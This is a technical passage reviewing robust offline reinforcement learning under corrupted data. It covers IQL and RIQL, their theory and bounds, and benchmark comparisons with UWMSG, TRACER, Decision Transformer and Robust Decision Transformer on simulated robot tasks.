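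These methods have no fixed horizon H. They multiply a reward received t steps later by γᵗ, where the discount γ is usually 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99, so 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of H.

### The three losses of IQL

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, designed IQL for clean data. It trains a state value V, an action value Q and a policy π, each with its own loss:

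- V minimises the average of |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s) and 1(u < 0) is 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise.
- Q minimises the average of (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))².
- π maximises the average of exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))) · log π(a | s).

All three averages are over logged records, so IQL never needs the value of an action that isn't in the log. Ordinary Q-learning takes a maximum over all actions in s′ and can pick one whose value the network has only extrapolated.

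The loss for V is a squared error that gives weight τ to positive errors and 1 − τ to negative ones. Its minimiser is called an expectile, which is the mean when τ = 0.5 and approaches the largest value as τ approaches 1. Suppose a fraction p of the records in some state contain an action worth 1 and the rest contain an action worth 0. Then V = τp / (τp + (1 − τ)(1 − p)). If the better action makes up 5% of the records, V is 0.11 for τ = 0.7, 0.32 for τ = 0.9 and 0.84 for τ = 0.99.

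Kostrikov and colleagues prove that V approaches the value of the best logged action as τ approaches 1, assuming clean data and an exact fit. In practice they use 0.7 for simulated robots and 0.9 for mazes, because larger values make training harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore describes V as approximating the value of better-than-average actions. A moderate τ also limits the harm from false records. If the 5% in the example appeared to be worth 1 but were really worth 0, V would be too high by 0.11 with τ = 0.7 and by 0.84 with τ = 0.99.

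IQL fits Q with a separate squared-error loss because an expectile of r + γV(s′) would overvalue any action that once led to a good state by chance. Squared error avoids this by averaging over outcomes, but a single corrupted next state can make that average badly wrong.

The policy imitates logged actions, giving more weight to those with a higher estimated advantage Q(s, a) − V(s). Kostrikov and colleagues cap the weight at 100, which an action reaches at an advantage of about 1.5 when β = 3. If the value estimates carry no information, all weights are about equal and the policy imitates the log as a whole. A method that searches for the action with the highest Q will find whichever action the network overestimates most. Yang and colleagues identify imitation as the main source of IQL's robustness, because performance fell to nearly zero when they replaced it with such a search. But if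 false rewards make the worst logged action look best, IQL imitates that action.

### Normalised observations

RIQL first normalizes every coordinate of the state to mean 0 and variance 1. It computes the mean and variance from the states and next states together, since either may be corrupted. Yang and colleagues note that earlier work found little benefit from normalization on clean data, but it helped IQL under most kinds of corruption. They suggest that normalization keeps features with large numerical values from dominating.

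The mean and variance are not robust. In a log of 10,000 records, one false entry 1,000 standard deviations from the mean multiplies the measured standard deviation by about seven, so normalization shrinks every correct value of that feature to a seventh of its proper scale.

### A Huber loss for false targets

False next states do more damage than false rewards because V was never trained on them. Adding noise to each coordinate of a robot's state can produce a posture that the robot cannot take, and the network's value for that posture may be far outside the possible range. That value enters the target r + γV(s′), then Q, and then V at other states. Yang and colleagues plotted the targets for one task and found that false next states gave the distribution heavy tails, while false rewards barely changed it. They measured the heaviness of the tails by kurtosis, which is the average fourth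 power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If 99 of 100 targets are equal and the other is far from them, the kurtosis is about 98.

RIQL therefore trains Q with the Huber loss of the error x:

x²/(2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise.

Here δ is a threshold, not a probability of failure. The slope of this loss is x/δ for a small error x and never exceeds 1 in size, so a target wrong by 1,000 has no more influence on the fit than one wrong by δ.

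Suppose ten records share a state and action. Nine have the correct target of 50, and the tenth has a false next state that gives a target of −950. Least squares returns the mean, −50. With the Huber loss, the estimate settles where the nine small pulls balance the one large pull, at 50 − δ/9:

| Loss | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Huber, δ = 1 | 49.9 |
| Huber, δ = 10 | 48.9 |
| Huber, δ = 100 | 38.9 |
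| Huber, δ = 900 or more | −50 |
| Squared error | −50 |

If V in this state is 50, least squares gives the action an advantage of −100, so the action gets almost no weight in the policy. With δ = 1, the advantage is −0.1, and the action keeps about 70% of its proper weight when β = 3.

If returns must lie between 0 and 100, clipping the false target to 0 would by itself raise the least-squares estimate to 45. Clipping limits the size of each error, while the Huber loss also reduces the influence of false targets within the possible range.

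The Huber loss limits the influence of extreme targets, whether they are false or rare but true. If the action really leads to disaster one time in ten, the correct value is −50, and the Huber estimate of 49.9 is dangerously wrong. Sun, Zhou and Fan (2017) point out in *Adaptive Huber Regression* that a fixed threshold gives a biased estimate of the mean when errors are asymmetric. This bias matters more for patients than for simulated robots, whose physics is deterministic.

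### False states and actions

A record's pull on the fitted parameters is the slope of the loss times the sensitivity of the prediction to those parameters at the logged state and action. The Huber loss limits only the slope. In the earlier example of fitting y = wx, 100 correct records had x = 0.1 and y = 0.1, and one false record with x = 1 and y = 0 lowered w from 1 to 0.5. The Huber loss with δ = 0.1 raises w to 0.9. But if the false record has x = 100, its pull can be as large as 100, while the combined pull of the correct records is at most 100 × 0.1 = 10. In that case w is close to 0 for every δ. Pensia and colleagues filter the covariates before fitting for this reason, but RIQL has no such step.

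A false state or action may also leave no unusual error to limit. For example, a record filed under the wrong drug may show an outcome that is ordinary for either drug.

RIQL also uses the Huber loss only for Q, while the loss for V is still an asymmetric squared error. In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues use a policy that outputs a single action and train it to minimize a weighted squared distance from the logged action. If nine equally weighted records in a state show an action of 0.2 and one falsely shows 1.0, the policy learns the average, 0.28. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports that false states still significantly reduce the performance of both IQL and RIQL.

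Yang and colleagues report that δ = 0.1 generally worked best for false states and actions, and δ = 1 for false next states. It is unclear what these values mean because the paper describes δ in two conflicting ways. By the published formula, a small δ makes the loss almost linear, but they write in the appendix that it makes the loss resemble the squared loss and brings the results closer to IQL's. If the appendix describes the code correctly, a nearly squared loss worked best for false states and actions, which fits the argument that the Huber loss helps little there. Anyone reproducing RIQL would need to check the definition in the code.

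### A low quantile instead of the minimum

Implementations of IQL usually train two Q networks and use the smaller of their values in the losses for V and the policy. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) keeps this minimum in its version of IQL. The networks' values tend to differ more on false records, so the minimum lowers the estimated value of those records and the policy imitates them less. Yang and colleagues found that IQL with a single network did worse under most kinds of corruption but better when next states were false, a case in which the minimum kept driving the values lower.

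To see how this can happen, suppose the two values are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. Their minimum is then on average 0.56σ below the mean. V learns from the minimum, and both networks then learn from V, so the reduction recurs at every step. With γ = 0.99 it adds up to 56σ. Heavy-tailed targets make this worse because the disagreement can grow with the values. If σ is 2% of the size of the value and we ignore rewards, each round of updates multiplies a negative value by 0.99 × 1.011, slightly more than 1, so the value falls without limit.

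RIQL trains K networks and uses the α-quantile of their values. It sorts the values from lowest to highest and takes the one at position α(K − 1) + 1, interpolating if the position is not a whole number. With K = 2 and α = 0, this is the minimum of the two networks' values. The table gives the average reduction for independent normal values.

| Rule | Value used | Average reduction | Weight on the lowest network |
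|---|---|---|---|
| K = 2, α = 0 | Lowest | 0.56σ | 100% |
| K = 5, α = 0.1 | Between lowest and second lowest | 0.90σ | 60% |
| K = 3, α = 0.25 | Halfway from lowest to middle | 0.42σ | 50% |
| K = 5, α = 0.25 | Second lowest | 0.50σ | 0% |
| K = 5, α = 0.5 | Median | 0 | 0% |

The quantile can therefore be more pessimistic than the minimum of two, as it is with K = 5 and α = 0.1, the settings Yang and colleagues found best when all four parts of the records were corrupted. With these settings, one failing network can still lower the result, and values in the 2% example would fall faster than with the minimum. When only the next states are false, Yang and colleagues advise a larger α, such as 0.25, and for one robot they used the median, which removes the reduction. The Huber loss also helps, because the networks' estimates differ less when extreme targets have little influence on them.

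The quantile affects the policy too. Suppose the networks' average advantage is zero for two records, but σ is 0.1 for one and 1 for the other. With K = 5, α = 0.25 and β = 3, their weights are 0.86 and 0.23. Ye and colleagues also give uncertain records less weight, but they do so in the regression for Q, while RIQL does so in the imitation step. True records with high uncertainty lose weight too.

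All K networks train on the same records and the same targets, so they can all make the same error. In the two-armed bandit from the lower bounds, all of them would learn a value near 1 for arm 1, and no quantile of their estimates would reveal the error.

### The robustness theorem for IQL

Yang and colleagues prove their theorem for plain IQL, without any of the three changes. The theorem bounds how much worse IQL performs when trained on the corrupted log instead of clean data. It assumes that IQL has already learned the optimal value function V*, so corruption affects only the policy step, and it sets β = 1.

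With clean data, the policy step imitates a target policy

π_E(a | s) ∝ π_μ(a | s) · exp(A*(s, a)),

where π_μ is the behaviour policy that produced the data and A* is the true advantage computed from V*. With corrupted data, it imitates a target π̃_E. This policy uses the action frequencies π_D of the corrupted log in place of π_μ, and corrupted rewards and next states in the advantage.

Two numbers describe the corruption of record i. The most that corruption can change the expected learning target at state s_i is ζ_i, taken over all actions and all value functions in the possible range. The largest factor by which π_D and π_μ differ at s_i, for any action and in either direction, is ζ′_i. Cumulative corruption is then

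ζ = Σ (2ζ_i + log ζ′_i),

summed over the N records. This ζ differs from that of Ye and colleagues, which counts each target error once and has no term for false states and actions.

The coverage constant M bounds two ratios at every state-action pair. One compares how often π_E visits the pair with the pair's share of the clean data, and the other compares π̃_E with the corrupted log. M is at least 1, and reaches 1 only if both policies visit pairs exactly as often as their data do. If R is the largest possible reward and J the expected return, the theorem says

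J(clean IQL) − J(corrupted IQL) ≤ (√(2M) · R/(1 − γ)²) · (√e₁ + √e₂) + (2R/(1 − γ)²) · √(Mζ/N).

Here e₁ and e₂ (ε₁ and ε₂ in the paper) measure each trained policy's error in imitating its target, and they usually shrink as the log grows. The last term is the effect of corruption.

The proof of the corruption term has three steps:

1. If two policies' action probabilities differ by a total of D in a typical state, their returns differ by at most DR/(1 − γ)².
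2. At each logged record, the ratio of π̃_E to π_E is at most exp(2ζ_i + 2 log ζ′_i). The coverage assumption turns the average of these exponents into a bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies, a measure of how far apart two distributions are.
3. Pinsker's inequality, which says that D is at most √2 times the square root of this divergence, gives the final bound.

### How small the corruption must be

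With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and M = 1, the corruption term is 20,000 · √(ζ/N). If rewards are never negative, returns lie between 0 and 100, so the bound is informative only if ζ/N is below 2.5 × 10⁻⁵.

A completely altered next state can move a target from the worst possible value to the best, a change of about 100, which adds about 200 to ζ. The bound then tolerates one such record in 8 million. A reward that is wrong by 1 adds 2 to ζ, and the bound tolerates one such record in 80,000. In a log of 10,000 records, a single such reward already makes the term 283. If M is 5 instead of 1, the tolerable fractions are five times smaller.

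Much of this looseness comes from Pinsker's inequality, and a more direct argument avoids it. The definitions of ζ_i and ζ′_i limit the ratio of the two target policies for every action at s_i, not only for the logged one. Let x_i = 2ζ_i + 2 log ζ′_i. If the ratio of two distributions always lies between exp(−x_i) and exp(x_i), their total difference D is at most x_i. Averaging over the log and applying coverage gives a corruption term of

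(MR/(1 − γ)²) · (1/N) Σ x_i ≤ (2MR/(1 − γ)²) · ζ/N,

which is linear in ζ. For false rewards and next states, the left side is 10,000 · ζ/N in the example. It tolerates one completely altered next state in 20,000 records, or one reward in 200 that is wrong by 1. These fractions are 400 times larger than before.

The linear bound improves most on the published one when every record is slightly wrong. If all rewards are off by 0.00001, no policy's return can change by more than 0.001, but the published bound allows a loss of 89 and the linear bound allows a loss of 0.2.

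If a constant fraction of the data is corrupted, ζ grows as fast as N, so both bounds retain an error that more data does not remove. Yang and colleagues call IQL robust provided that ζ grows more slowly than N, a condition they describe as mild. The condition fails if an adversary can alter 1% of every log, however large.

False actions can raise ζ by much more than their number, because ζ′_i depends on the frequencies of all actions in a state. In the hospital log, 500 of the 4,000 records of severe patients show drug B. If an adversary relabels 250 of them as drug A, the frequency of B halves, and each of the 4,000 records adds log 2 to ζ, for a total of about 2,770. If the adversary relabels all 500, ζ is infinite.

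The same definition causes problems on clean data. Yang and colleagues say that log ζ′_i is zero when states and actions are uncorrupted, but this holds only if the logged frequencies exactly equal the true probabilities. In a log of robot movements, exact states hardly ever repeat, so most actions the behaviour policy might have taken have a logged frequency of zero, which makes ζ infinite even if every record is true. The theorem gives a finite bound only in small tabular problems where the log contains every action the behaviour policy might take in each logged state.

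### What the comparison leaves out

A small bound would show that corruption does little harm to IQL, but IQL could still be far from optimal. Suppose clinicians prescribe two drugs equally often and one is better by 0.1. With β = 1, the target policy prescribes the better drug 52.5% of the time. Even on a perfect log, this is 0.0475 worse on average than always prescribing it. A larger β reduces this loss but makes the policy more sensitive to false values, since ζ_i is multiplied by β in the proof. Yang and colleagues use β = 3 in their experiments.

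Assuming that V* is already known leaves out more, because false next states harm IQL mainly by corrupting the values it learns, and an error in one value spreads to others through the targets. This cannot happen in the theorem, where both policies use the same correct V*. Yang and colleagues connect the theorem to their experiments by saying that heavy-tailed targets make ζ_i large. But ζ_i is defined only over value functions within the possible range, so it doesn't include the extreme values that networks assign to impossible states.

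They defend the assumption in an appendix with a limiting argument. As N goes to infinity, regression with the Huber loss recovers the true expected targets, and the result of Kostrikov and colleagues then gives the optimal values as τ approaches 1. This argument requires infinite data, a τ close to 1 rather than the 0.7 they use, and the noise condition of their Huber lemma. The resulting values are also optimal only among actions in the corrupted log, which may include actions that nobody took.

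The appendix also compares the theorem with Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for partial coverage. Yang and colleagues write that if an adversary corrupts εN records, then ζ is at most εN and both methods have an error of order √ε. This bound on ζ assumes that each false record adds at most 1, but one altered next state can add 200 when γ = 0.99. The error is still of order √ε for false rewards and next states, with a larger constant, but the relabelled prescriptions show that this rate can fail for false actions.

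Zhang and colleagues bound the gap to any covered policy and account for the errors from learning values, whereas Yang and colleagues bound only the gap to clean IQL. However, IQL needs neither ε nor a robust regression oracle, and its theorem allows every record to be slightly wrong. Yang and colleagues also say that IQL outperforms methods of the same type as R-LSVI in experiments, but the methods they name, EDAC and MSG, are pessimistic deep methods without robust regression, so the comparison doesn't test R-LSVI itself.

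### What the Huber lemma assumes

The lemma supports the use of the Huber loss for Q. For a fixed V, it assumes that every logged target equals its true expectation plus noise:

r + γV(s′) = E[r + γV(s′) | s, a] + noise.

The noise must have mean zero and a finite moment of order 1 + ν for some ν > 0, so its variance may be infinite when ν is below 1. By the lemma, the largest error of Q at any state-action pair is of order N^(−min(ν/(1+ν), 1/2)). This is the usual 1/√N when the variance is finite, and N^(−1/3) when ν = 0.5.

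As printed, the condition requires the noise to have mean zero given the state, the action and the next state. If the reward is deterministic, these three determine the noise, so the noise would have to be zero. The lemma follows from a theorem of Sun and colleagues that conditions only on the covariates, which here are the state and action. Yang and colleagues presumably mean the same.

Random errors can satisfy the mean-zero condition if they raise and lower targets equally. An adversary who always replaces next states with bad ones violates the condition. In the example with nine targets of 50 and one of −950, the errors average −100. Sun and colleagues distinguish their heavy-tailed setting from Huber's contamination model.

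The proof treats each state-action pair as a separate feature and applies the theorem of Sun and colleagues, which requires the uniform coverage ξ to stay above a positive constant. The lemma therefore requires every pair to appear in the log, a much stronger condition than a finite M. It also assumes that V is fixed in advance, although RIQL learns V from the same records. *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) proves error bounds for neural networks trained with the Huber loss under heavy-tailed noise. These bounds could replace the tabular argument, but the mean-zero assumption would still be needed.

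To obtain their rate, Sun and colleagues let the Huber threshold grow with the sample size N, in proportion to √N when the variance is finite, because a fixed threshold would leave a bias. RIQL keeps its threshold δ fixed during training, at values between 0.1 and 3 in the main experiments, and the lemma does not cover that choice. Suppose a tenth of a pair's targets are always −950 and the rest are 50. With a growing threshold, the Huber estimate eventually reaches −50, the same as least squares. With a fixed threshold of 1, it stays at 49.9 however large the log becomes.

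## Experiments on deliberately corrupted benchmark data

No theorem predicts how much better RIQL should perform than IQL, so the evidence for its advantage comes from experiments. Later papers on deep methods have largely kept the procedure Yang and colleagues used to test RIQL. RIQL had the highest average score when it appeared in 2023, but at least two methods from 2024 have higher reported averages.

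### The attack and the score

The logs come from D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets released in 2020. The main experiments use three simulated robots that have to move forward. HalfCheetah and Walker2d have two legs, and Hopper has one. An online algorithm produced the logs while it was still learning, so they contain both poor and competent behaviour. The Walker2d log has about 300,000 records.

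In each experiment, Yang and colleagues pick 30% of the records at random and alter one part of each:

| Part of the record | Random corruption | Adversarial corruption |
|---|---|---|
| State | Add up to one standard deviation of noise to each coordinate | Change each coordinate by up to one standard deviation so that the logged action looks as bad as possible |
| Action | Same noise | Change the action in the same way |
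| Reward | Replace with a random number from −30 to 30 | Reverse the sign |
| Next state | Same noise | Make the next state look as bad as possible |

To find the adversarial changes, they first train EDAC, a pessimistic deep method, on the clean log. They then use 100 steps of gradient descent to lower EDAC's value estimate. (They write c for the fraction of altered records and ε for the size of the change.)

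The random noise is uniform, so its typical size is about 0.58 standard deviations. The range for rewards is much wider because Yang and colleagues found that small random errors in rewards did little harm.

Even the adversarial attack is weaker than ε-contamination in one respect, because it computes the false values by gradient descent but selects the records to corrupt at random. About 30% of the records in every part of the log are therefore corrupted, and the adversary cannot concentrate on a rare action as it does in the lower bounds.

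The attack on next states is also somewhat artificial. In a log kept in its original order, each record's next state is the state of the following record, so anyone could find the false next states by comparing the two, and could usually restore them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't consider logs that store the two as a single entry, but reply that training programs usually load records as separate tuples, which errors or intruders can alter in memory.

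Each policy is tested in the clean simulator on ten episodes of up to 1,000 steps. A score of 0 means random behaviour and 100 means expert performance. Every reported number is an average over four training runs with different random seeds.

### Seven methods compared

Each column of the table averages twelve experiments, one for each combination of robot and altered part. The last two columns give the average loss relative to training on clean data.

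| Method | Random | Adversarial | Loss, random | Loss, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 23.7 | 20.5 | 0.4% | 13.4% |
| EDAC | 23.5 | 21.7 | 68.5% | 71.2% |
| MSG | 17.0 | 13.7 | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| CQL | 35.5 | 26.6 | 42.3% | 66.8% |
| SQL | 33.8 | 25.8 | 45.0% | 57.5% |
| IQL | 43.6 | 33.1 | 31.2% | 46.0% |
| RIQL | 60.0 | 56.2 | 17.0% | 22.0% |

Behaviour cloning imitates all logged actions equally. It does not use rewards or next states, so the half of the attacks that corrupt them cannot affect it, but its score is low even on clean data. EDAC and MSG train many value networks and penalise actions on which the networks disagree. CQL lowers the values of actions outside the log. SQL, like IQL, learns its policy by weighted imitation.

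EDAC's average combines very uneven results. On Hopper with random corruption, it scores 100.8 when the actions are corrupted, the best result of any method, but only 0.8 to 2.6 when the states, rewards or next states are corrupted. A separate test on Walker2d varies the corrupted fraction from 0 to 50%. Corrupting the states, rewards or next states in just 10% of the records seriously harms the performance of EDAC and MSG.

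Averaging over the three robots shows where RIQL improves on IQL:

| Altered part | IQL, random | RIQL, random | IQL, adversarial | RIQL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 33.5 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Action | 63.3 | 72.7 | 31.0 | 53.8 |
| Reward | 59.1 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| Next state | 18.6 | 57.6 | 9.3 | 54.0 |

Tests with false next states account for about 59% of RIQL's total gain over IQL under random corruption and 48% under adversarial corruption. On Hopper, IQL learns almost nothing from data with false next states, scoring 1.3 under both kinds of corruption, while RIQL scores 51.5 under random corruption and 65.7 under adversarial corruption. The adversarial results vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 21 points for both Hopper and Walker2d, but RIQL's gains over IQL in those two tests are about 60 points, too large to be due to chance.

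RIQL has the best score in 9 of the 12 experiments with random corruption. On HalfCheetah, it loses to behaviour cloning when states are corrupted (27.3 against 33.4) and to MSG when actions are corrupted (42.9 against 52.0). It also loses to EDAC in one Hopper experiment. Under adversarial corruption, CQL scores far higher than RIQL on Hopper with corrupted states (78.0 against 50.8), and MSG has the best score on HalfCheetah with corrupted actions or rewards. With adversarially corrupted next states on HalfCheetah, RIQL and behaviour cloning both score 35.8, so learning values from that dataset brings no benefit.

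### When the adversary does less harm than noise

Random noise can do more harm than the adversarial attack, which uses gradient descent on EDAC's values to generate corrupted data. With false states, RIQL averages 52.2 under the attack and 39.4 under random noise, and CQL averages 48 and 24. The attack generates states to which EDAC assigns low values, and these need not be the states that do the most harm to another method. The adversarial scores are therefore not worst cases for RIQL, and an attack designed against RIQL itself might do more harm.

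Yang and colleagues also doubled the size of the changes for Walker2d and Hopper. This made almost no difference with random corruption, where RIQL's average over the two robots went from 70.5 to 71.6 and IQL's from 47.6 to 46.6. With adversarial corruption, RIQL fell from 66 to 47 and IQL from 33 to 21. Most of RIQL's loss came from false actions and from Hopper. RIQL cannot restore wrongly recorded actions, and its score on Walker2d with false actions dropped from 66.1 to 7.9.

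The rankings were similar on two other datasets. On the first, an equal mix of expert and mediocre behaviour, RIQL averaged 95.3 under random corruption, IQL 81.5 and behaviour cloning 69.3. In the second, AntMaze, a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and is rewarded only at the goal. With 20% of the records altered and smaller changes to states, RIQL averaged 34.5 and IQL 19.4, while behaviour cloning and EDAC never reached the goal.

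### Which change to IQL matters

Yang and colleagues tested what each component of RIQL contributes by removing the components one at a time. On Walker2d and Hopper, they altered all four elements of the records, each in a separately chosen 20% of the log, so about 59% of the records contained at least one false entry. Removing the Huber loss reduced performance the most, and the full method performed best.

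When the data had only one kind of corruption at a time, normalisation helped against all four kinds. The Huber loss helped mainly when rewards or next states were corrupted, while the quantile over several networks was more useful against corrupted states and actions.

These changes add little computation. A thousand updates took 9.2 seconds with RIQL and 8.7 with IQL, compared with 22.8 for CQL. The full three million updates therefore take RIQL about 7.7 hours.

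### Settings tuned for each attack

RIQL has three settings: the number of networks K, the quantile α and the Huber threshold δ. Yang and colleagues searched over 24 combinations of these settings and list a separate choice for each robot and each corrupted part of the data, under both random and adversarial corruption. They recommend K = 5, α = 0.1 and δ = 1 when all parts of the data may be corrupted, but use that combination in only 4 of the 24 main experiments. They ran IQL with the same β and τ throughout.

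They do not say how they chose the best combination. The only performance measure they describe is the return in the clean simulator, which a learner with only a corrupted log would not have. The choice also depends on knowing which part of the records is false.

If RIQL's settings were chosen using the same four runs that are reported, some of the gain is luck. If all 24 combinations of settings were equally good, the best of their averages would typically exceed the true value by about two standard errors. Given the reported variation between runs, that is about 4 points under random corruption and 7 under adversarial corruption. RIQL's average gains over IQL are 16 and 23 points, so this kind of luck could explain a quarter to a third of them, but not the gains with false next states. However, the combinations probably aren't equally good, and someone who cannot tune RIQL to the attack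 should expect a smaller benefit than the published one.

### UWMSG and the weighting of uncertain records

UWMSG is the neural-network version of the weighting method that Ye and colleagues analysed. It changes MSG only by adding weights. For each record, it multiplies the standard deviation of ten networks' value estimates by a tuned constant and limits the result to between 1 and 10. It then divides the record's squared error by the square of this number, so an uncertain record can lose up to 99% of its weight.

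Ye and colleagues altered only rewards or next states, in 10% to 30% of the records, and ran every experiment with ten seeds. UWMSG earned an average return of 2,213 against MSG's 1,084, an improvement of 104%. HalfCheetah accounts for about two thirds of the difference because these are raw returns and its returns are the largest. On Walker2d and Hopper alone, UWMSG averaged 1,583 against MSG's 1,037, an improvement of 53%. UWMSG did better than MSG in all twelve experiments, though by only 100 points on Hopper with reversed rewards (751 against 651).

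Tuning favoured UWMSG here as well. Both methods used the same degree of pessimism, but UWMSG had an additional constant that Ye and colleagues chose from five values for each task. They also varied the strength of the attack by task, because some robots tolerated more corruption than others.

Yang and colleagues later ran UWMSG on their own, more heavily corrupted logs. The scores, averaged over the three robots, are:

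| Altered part and attack | MSG | UWMSG | RIQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, random | 20.3 | 55.6 | 70.5 |
| Reward, adversarial | 26.6 | 40.1 | 65.0 |
| Next state, random | 7.2 | 9.6 | 57.6 |
| Next state, adversarial | −0.3 | 4.6 | 54.0 |

Weighting clearly helps when rewards are false, but when 30% of the next states are false, UWMSG is nearly as bad as MSG. Ye and colleagues found larger benefits with false next states on Walker2d and Hopper, but they altered only 10% of the records, by at most half a standard deviation. Yang and colleagues suspect that the uncertainty estimate is unstable. One possible reason is that the weights come from the same networks that the false targets distort, whereas in the theory they depend only on the logged states and actions.

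### TRACER and the entropy of value estimates

*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), by a different group from the one behind RIQL, also gives less weight to uncertain records. Its method, TRACER, keeps RIQL's Huber loss, quantile and weighted imitation, but each value network estimates a whole distribution of returns for an action instead of a single value. Three more networks reconstruct a record's state, action and reward, each from the record's other parts and the estimated returns. TRACER trains the value networks to give similar estimates for the logged record and its reconstructions.

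It then uses entropy to measure the spread of the estimated returns, and divides the loss for the reconstructions by the exponential of that entropy. False records are expected to produce wider distributions because they conflict with the rest of the log, but a record with a truly unpredictable outcome would too.

To test this idea, they repeatedly drew 32 altered and 32 clean records and compared the average entropy of the two groups. As training went on, the altered group had the higher average in a growing share of draws. But a method that weights individual records has to recognise altered ones one at a time, which is much harder than comparing groups. If an altered record had higher entropy than a clean one 60% of the time and the values were normally distributed, the average of 32 altered records would be higher than that of 32 clean ones about 92% of the time.

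When one part of the records is altered, TRACER averages 61.1 under random corruption and 58.1 under adversarial corruption, compared with 60.0 and 56.2 for RIQL. Both differences are only slightly larger than one standard error. The RIQL scores and their variation between runs match the published RIQL results to the last decimal, so they appear to have been copied rather than rerun. Small differences in software could therefore account for a gap of one or two points.

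The more informative experiment alters all four parts of the records at once, each in a separately chosen 30% of the log. About 76% of the records then contain at least one false entry. RIQL's developers had not published scores for this attack, so Yang, Wang and colleagues had to run the other methods themselves:

| Method | Average score, all four parts altered |
|---|---|
| TRACER | 24.5 |
| RIQL | 20.3 |
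| IQL | 18.3 |
| Behaviour cloning | 16.0 |
| MSG | 7.5 |
| UWMSG | 7.1 |
| CQL | 4.7 |
| EDAC | 0.7 |

RIQL's developers reported a clear lead over IQL with 10% or 20% of each part of the data altered. At 30%, the lead shrinks to 2 points, well within the variation between runs, and IQL does better on Walker2d under adversarial corruption (16.6 against 9.2). RIQL is also only slightly better than imitating every logged action. TRACER leads RIQL by about one and a half standard errors. It is ahead in all six experiments, though by less than 0.1 point in one of them.

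The same group reran UWMSG with one part altered and obtained averages of 27.5 and 17.5, somewhat below the 34.0 and 20.0 that RIQL's developers reported. Both groups found that UWMSG did fairly well with false rewards and failed with false next states. Their results differed most for random changes to Walker2d's actions, where one group measured 61.2 and the other 31.5. Differences this large between groups make a lead of one or two points hard to interpret.

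TRACER's settings also vary with the robot and the attack. Its theorem is similar to the one for IQL, but has √(1 − exp(−Mζ/N)) in place of √(Mζ/N). These terms are almost equal when corruption is small, so TRACER's bound is no more informative than IQL's for a realistic log.

### False states and the use of history

False states remain the hardest single corruption for RIQL when the noise is random. As a remedy, *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) keeps the losses of IQL and RIQL but trains both with an optimiser that looks for parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters change slightly. It reports that this makes both algorithms more robust.

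Another remedy is to give the policy more than one state as input. Decision Transformer (2021) treats a trajectory as a sequence and learns to predict the next action, much as a language model predicts the next word. Its input is a series of recent states and actions, along with the return-to-go, which is the total reward from that point to the end of the episode. When the policy is used, the network is given a high target return and picks actions that went with high returns in the log. The method has no value networks, so errors can't spread from one value estimate to another.

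Yang and colleagues reported results for this method in an appendix. With random noise in the states, it beat RIQL on all three robots, averaging 51 points to RIQL's 39. A single corrupted state matters less when the preceding states are also available.

Decision Transformer also did well with false rewards, averaging 61. Adding up rewards over an episode explains part of this. In an episode of 1,000 steps, 300 random rewards between −30 and 30 typically add an error of about 300 to the total, while good policies for Hopper and Walker2d earn several thousand. The random rewards also remove about 30% of the true total, but this happens in every episode, so good episodes still have higher totals than bad ones.

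False actions, however, harm this method badly, because its network learns to predict the logged action. With false actions it averaged only 21, compared with 73 for RIQL. Over all twelve experiments, it averaged 46.0 under random corruption and 42.7 under adversarial corruption, well behind RIQL.

### Robust Decision Transformer

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, made three changes to Decision Transformer and called the result Robust Decision Transformer (RDT). The network predicts rewards as well as actions.

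The first change, embedding dropout, protects against false inputs. During training, it sets a random 10% to 30% of the network's internal features to zero, so the network cannot depend too much on any one of them. Dropping whole states worked less well because it removes too much information from trajectories that are already corrupted.

The second change gives each logged action and reward the weight exp(−βx²), where x is the network's current prediction error and β is a tuned constant. With β = 1, an error of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.78 and an error of 2 gives a weight of 0.02. An extreme value therefore has almost no influence on the fit, whereas under the Huber loss its influence levels off at a constant. The disadvantage is that a rare but correct action also has a large error and so gets little weight.

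The third change corrects the logged data. When the prediction error for an action or reward is far above average, RDT permanently replaces the logged value with its prediction and recomputes the return-to-go. Xu and colleagues report that the difference between the corrected actions and the true ones fell steadily to almost zero.

To decide which errors are "far above average", they divide the excess error by its standard deviation and suggest a threshold of about 5. In any distribution, at most one value in 26 can be five or more standard deviations above the average, so a single pass could correct at most 4% of the log. But the printed formula also multiplies the threshold by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the threshold is then 1 instead of 5, and many more records qualify. Anyone reproducing the method should check which version the code uses.

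### Why RIQL falls behind on small logs

Xu and colleagues changed the benchmark to store each state only once, so a false state is also a false next state for the record before it. This removes the inconsistency that would otherwise reveal false next states. It also makes the benchmark harder for methods that learn from separate records, because if 30% of the states are false, about 51% of the records contain at least one.

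The experiments also used much less data, keeping 10% of the trajectories for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, and 1% for Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand. They used all the data for Kitchen, in which a robot arm operates household objects, because those datasets were already small. The table gives average scores when 30% of the states, actions or rewards are corrupted.

| Logs and attack | Behaviour cloning | RIQL | Decision Transformer | RDT |
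|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three walking robots, random | 9.1 | 13.7 | 21.2 | 28.0 |
| Kitchen, random | 25.3 | 35.4 | 33.6 | 47.3 |
| Adroit, random | 58.9 | 38.9 | 80.6 | 98.2 |
| All tasks, random | 31.1 | 29.3 | 45.1 | 57.8 |
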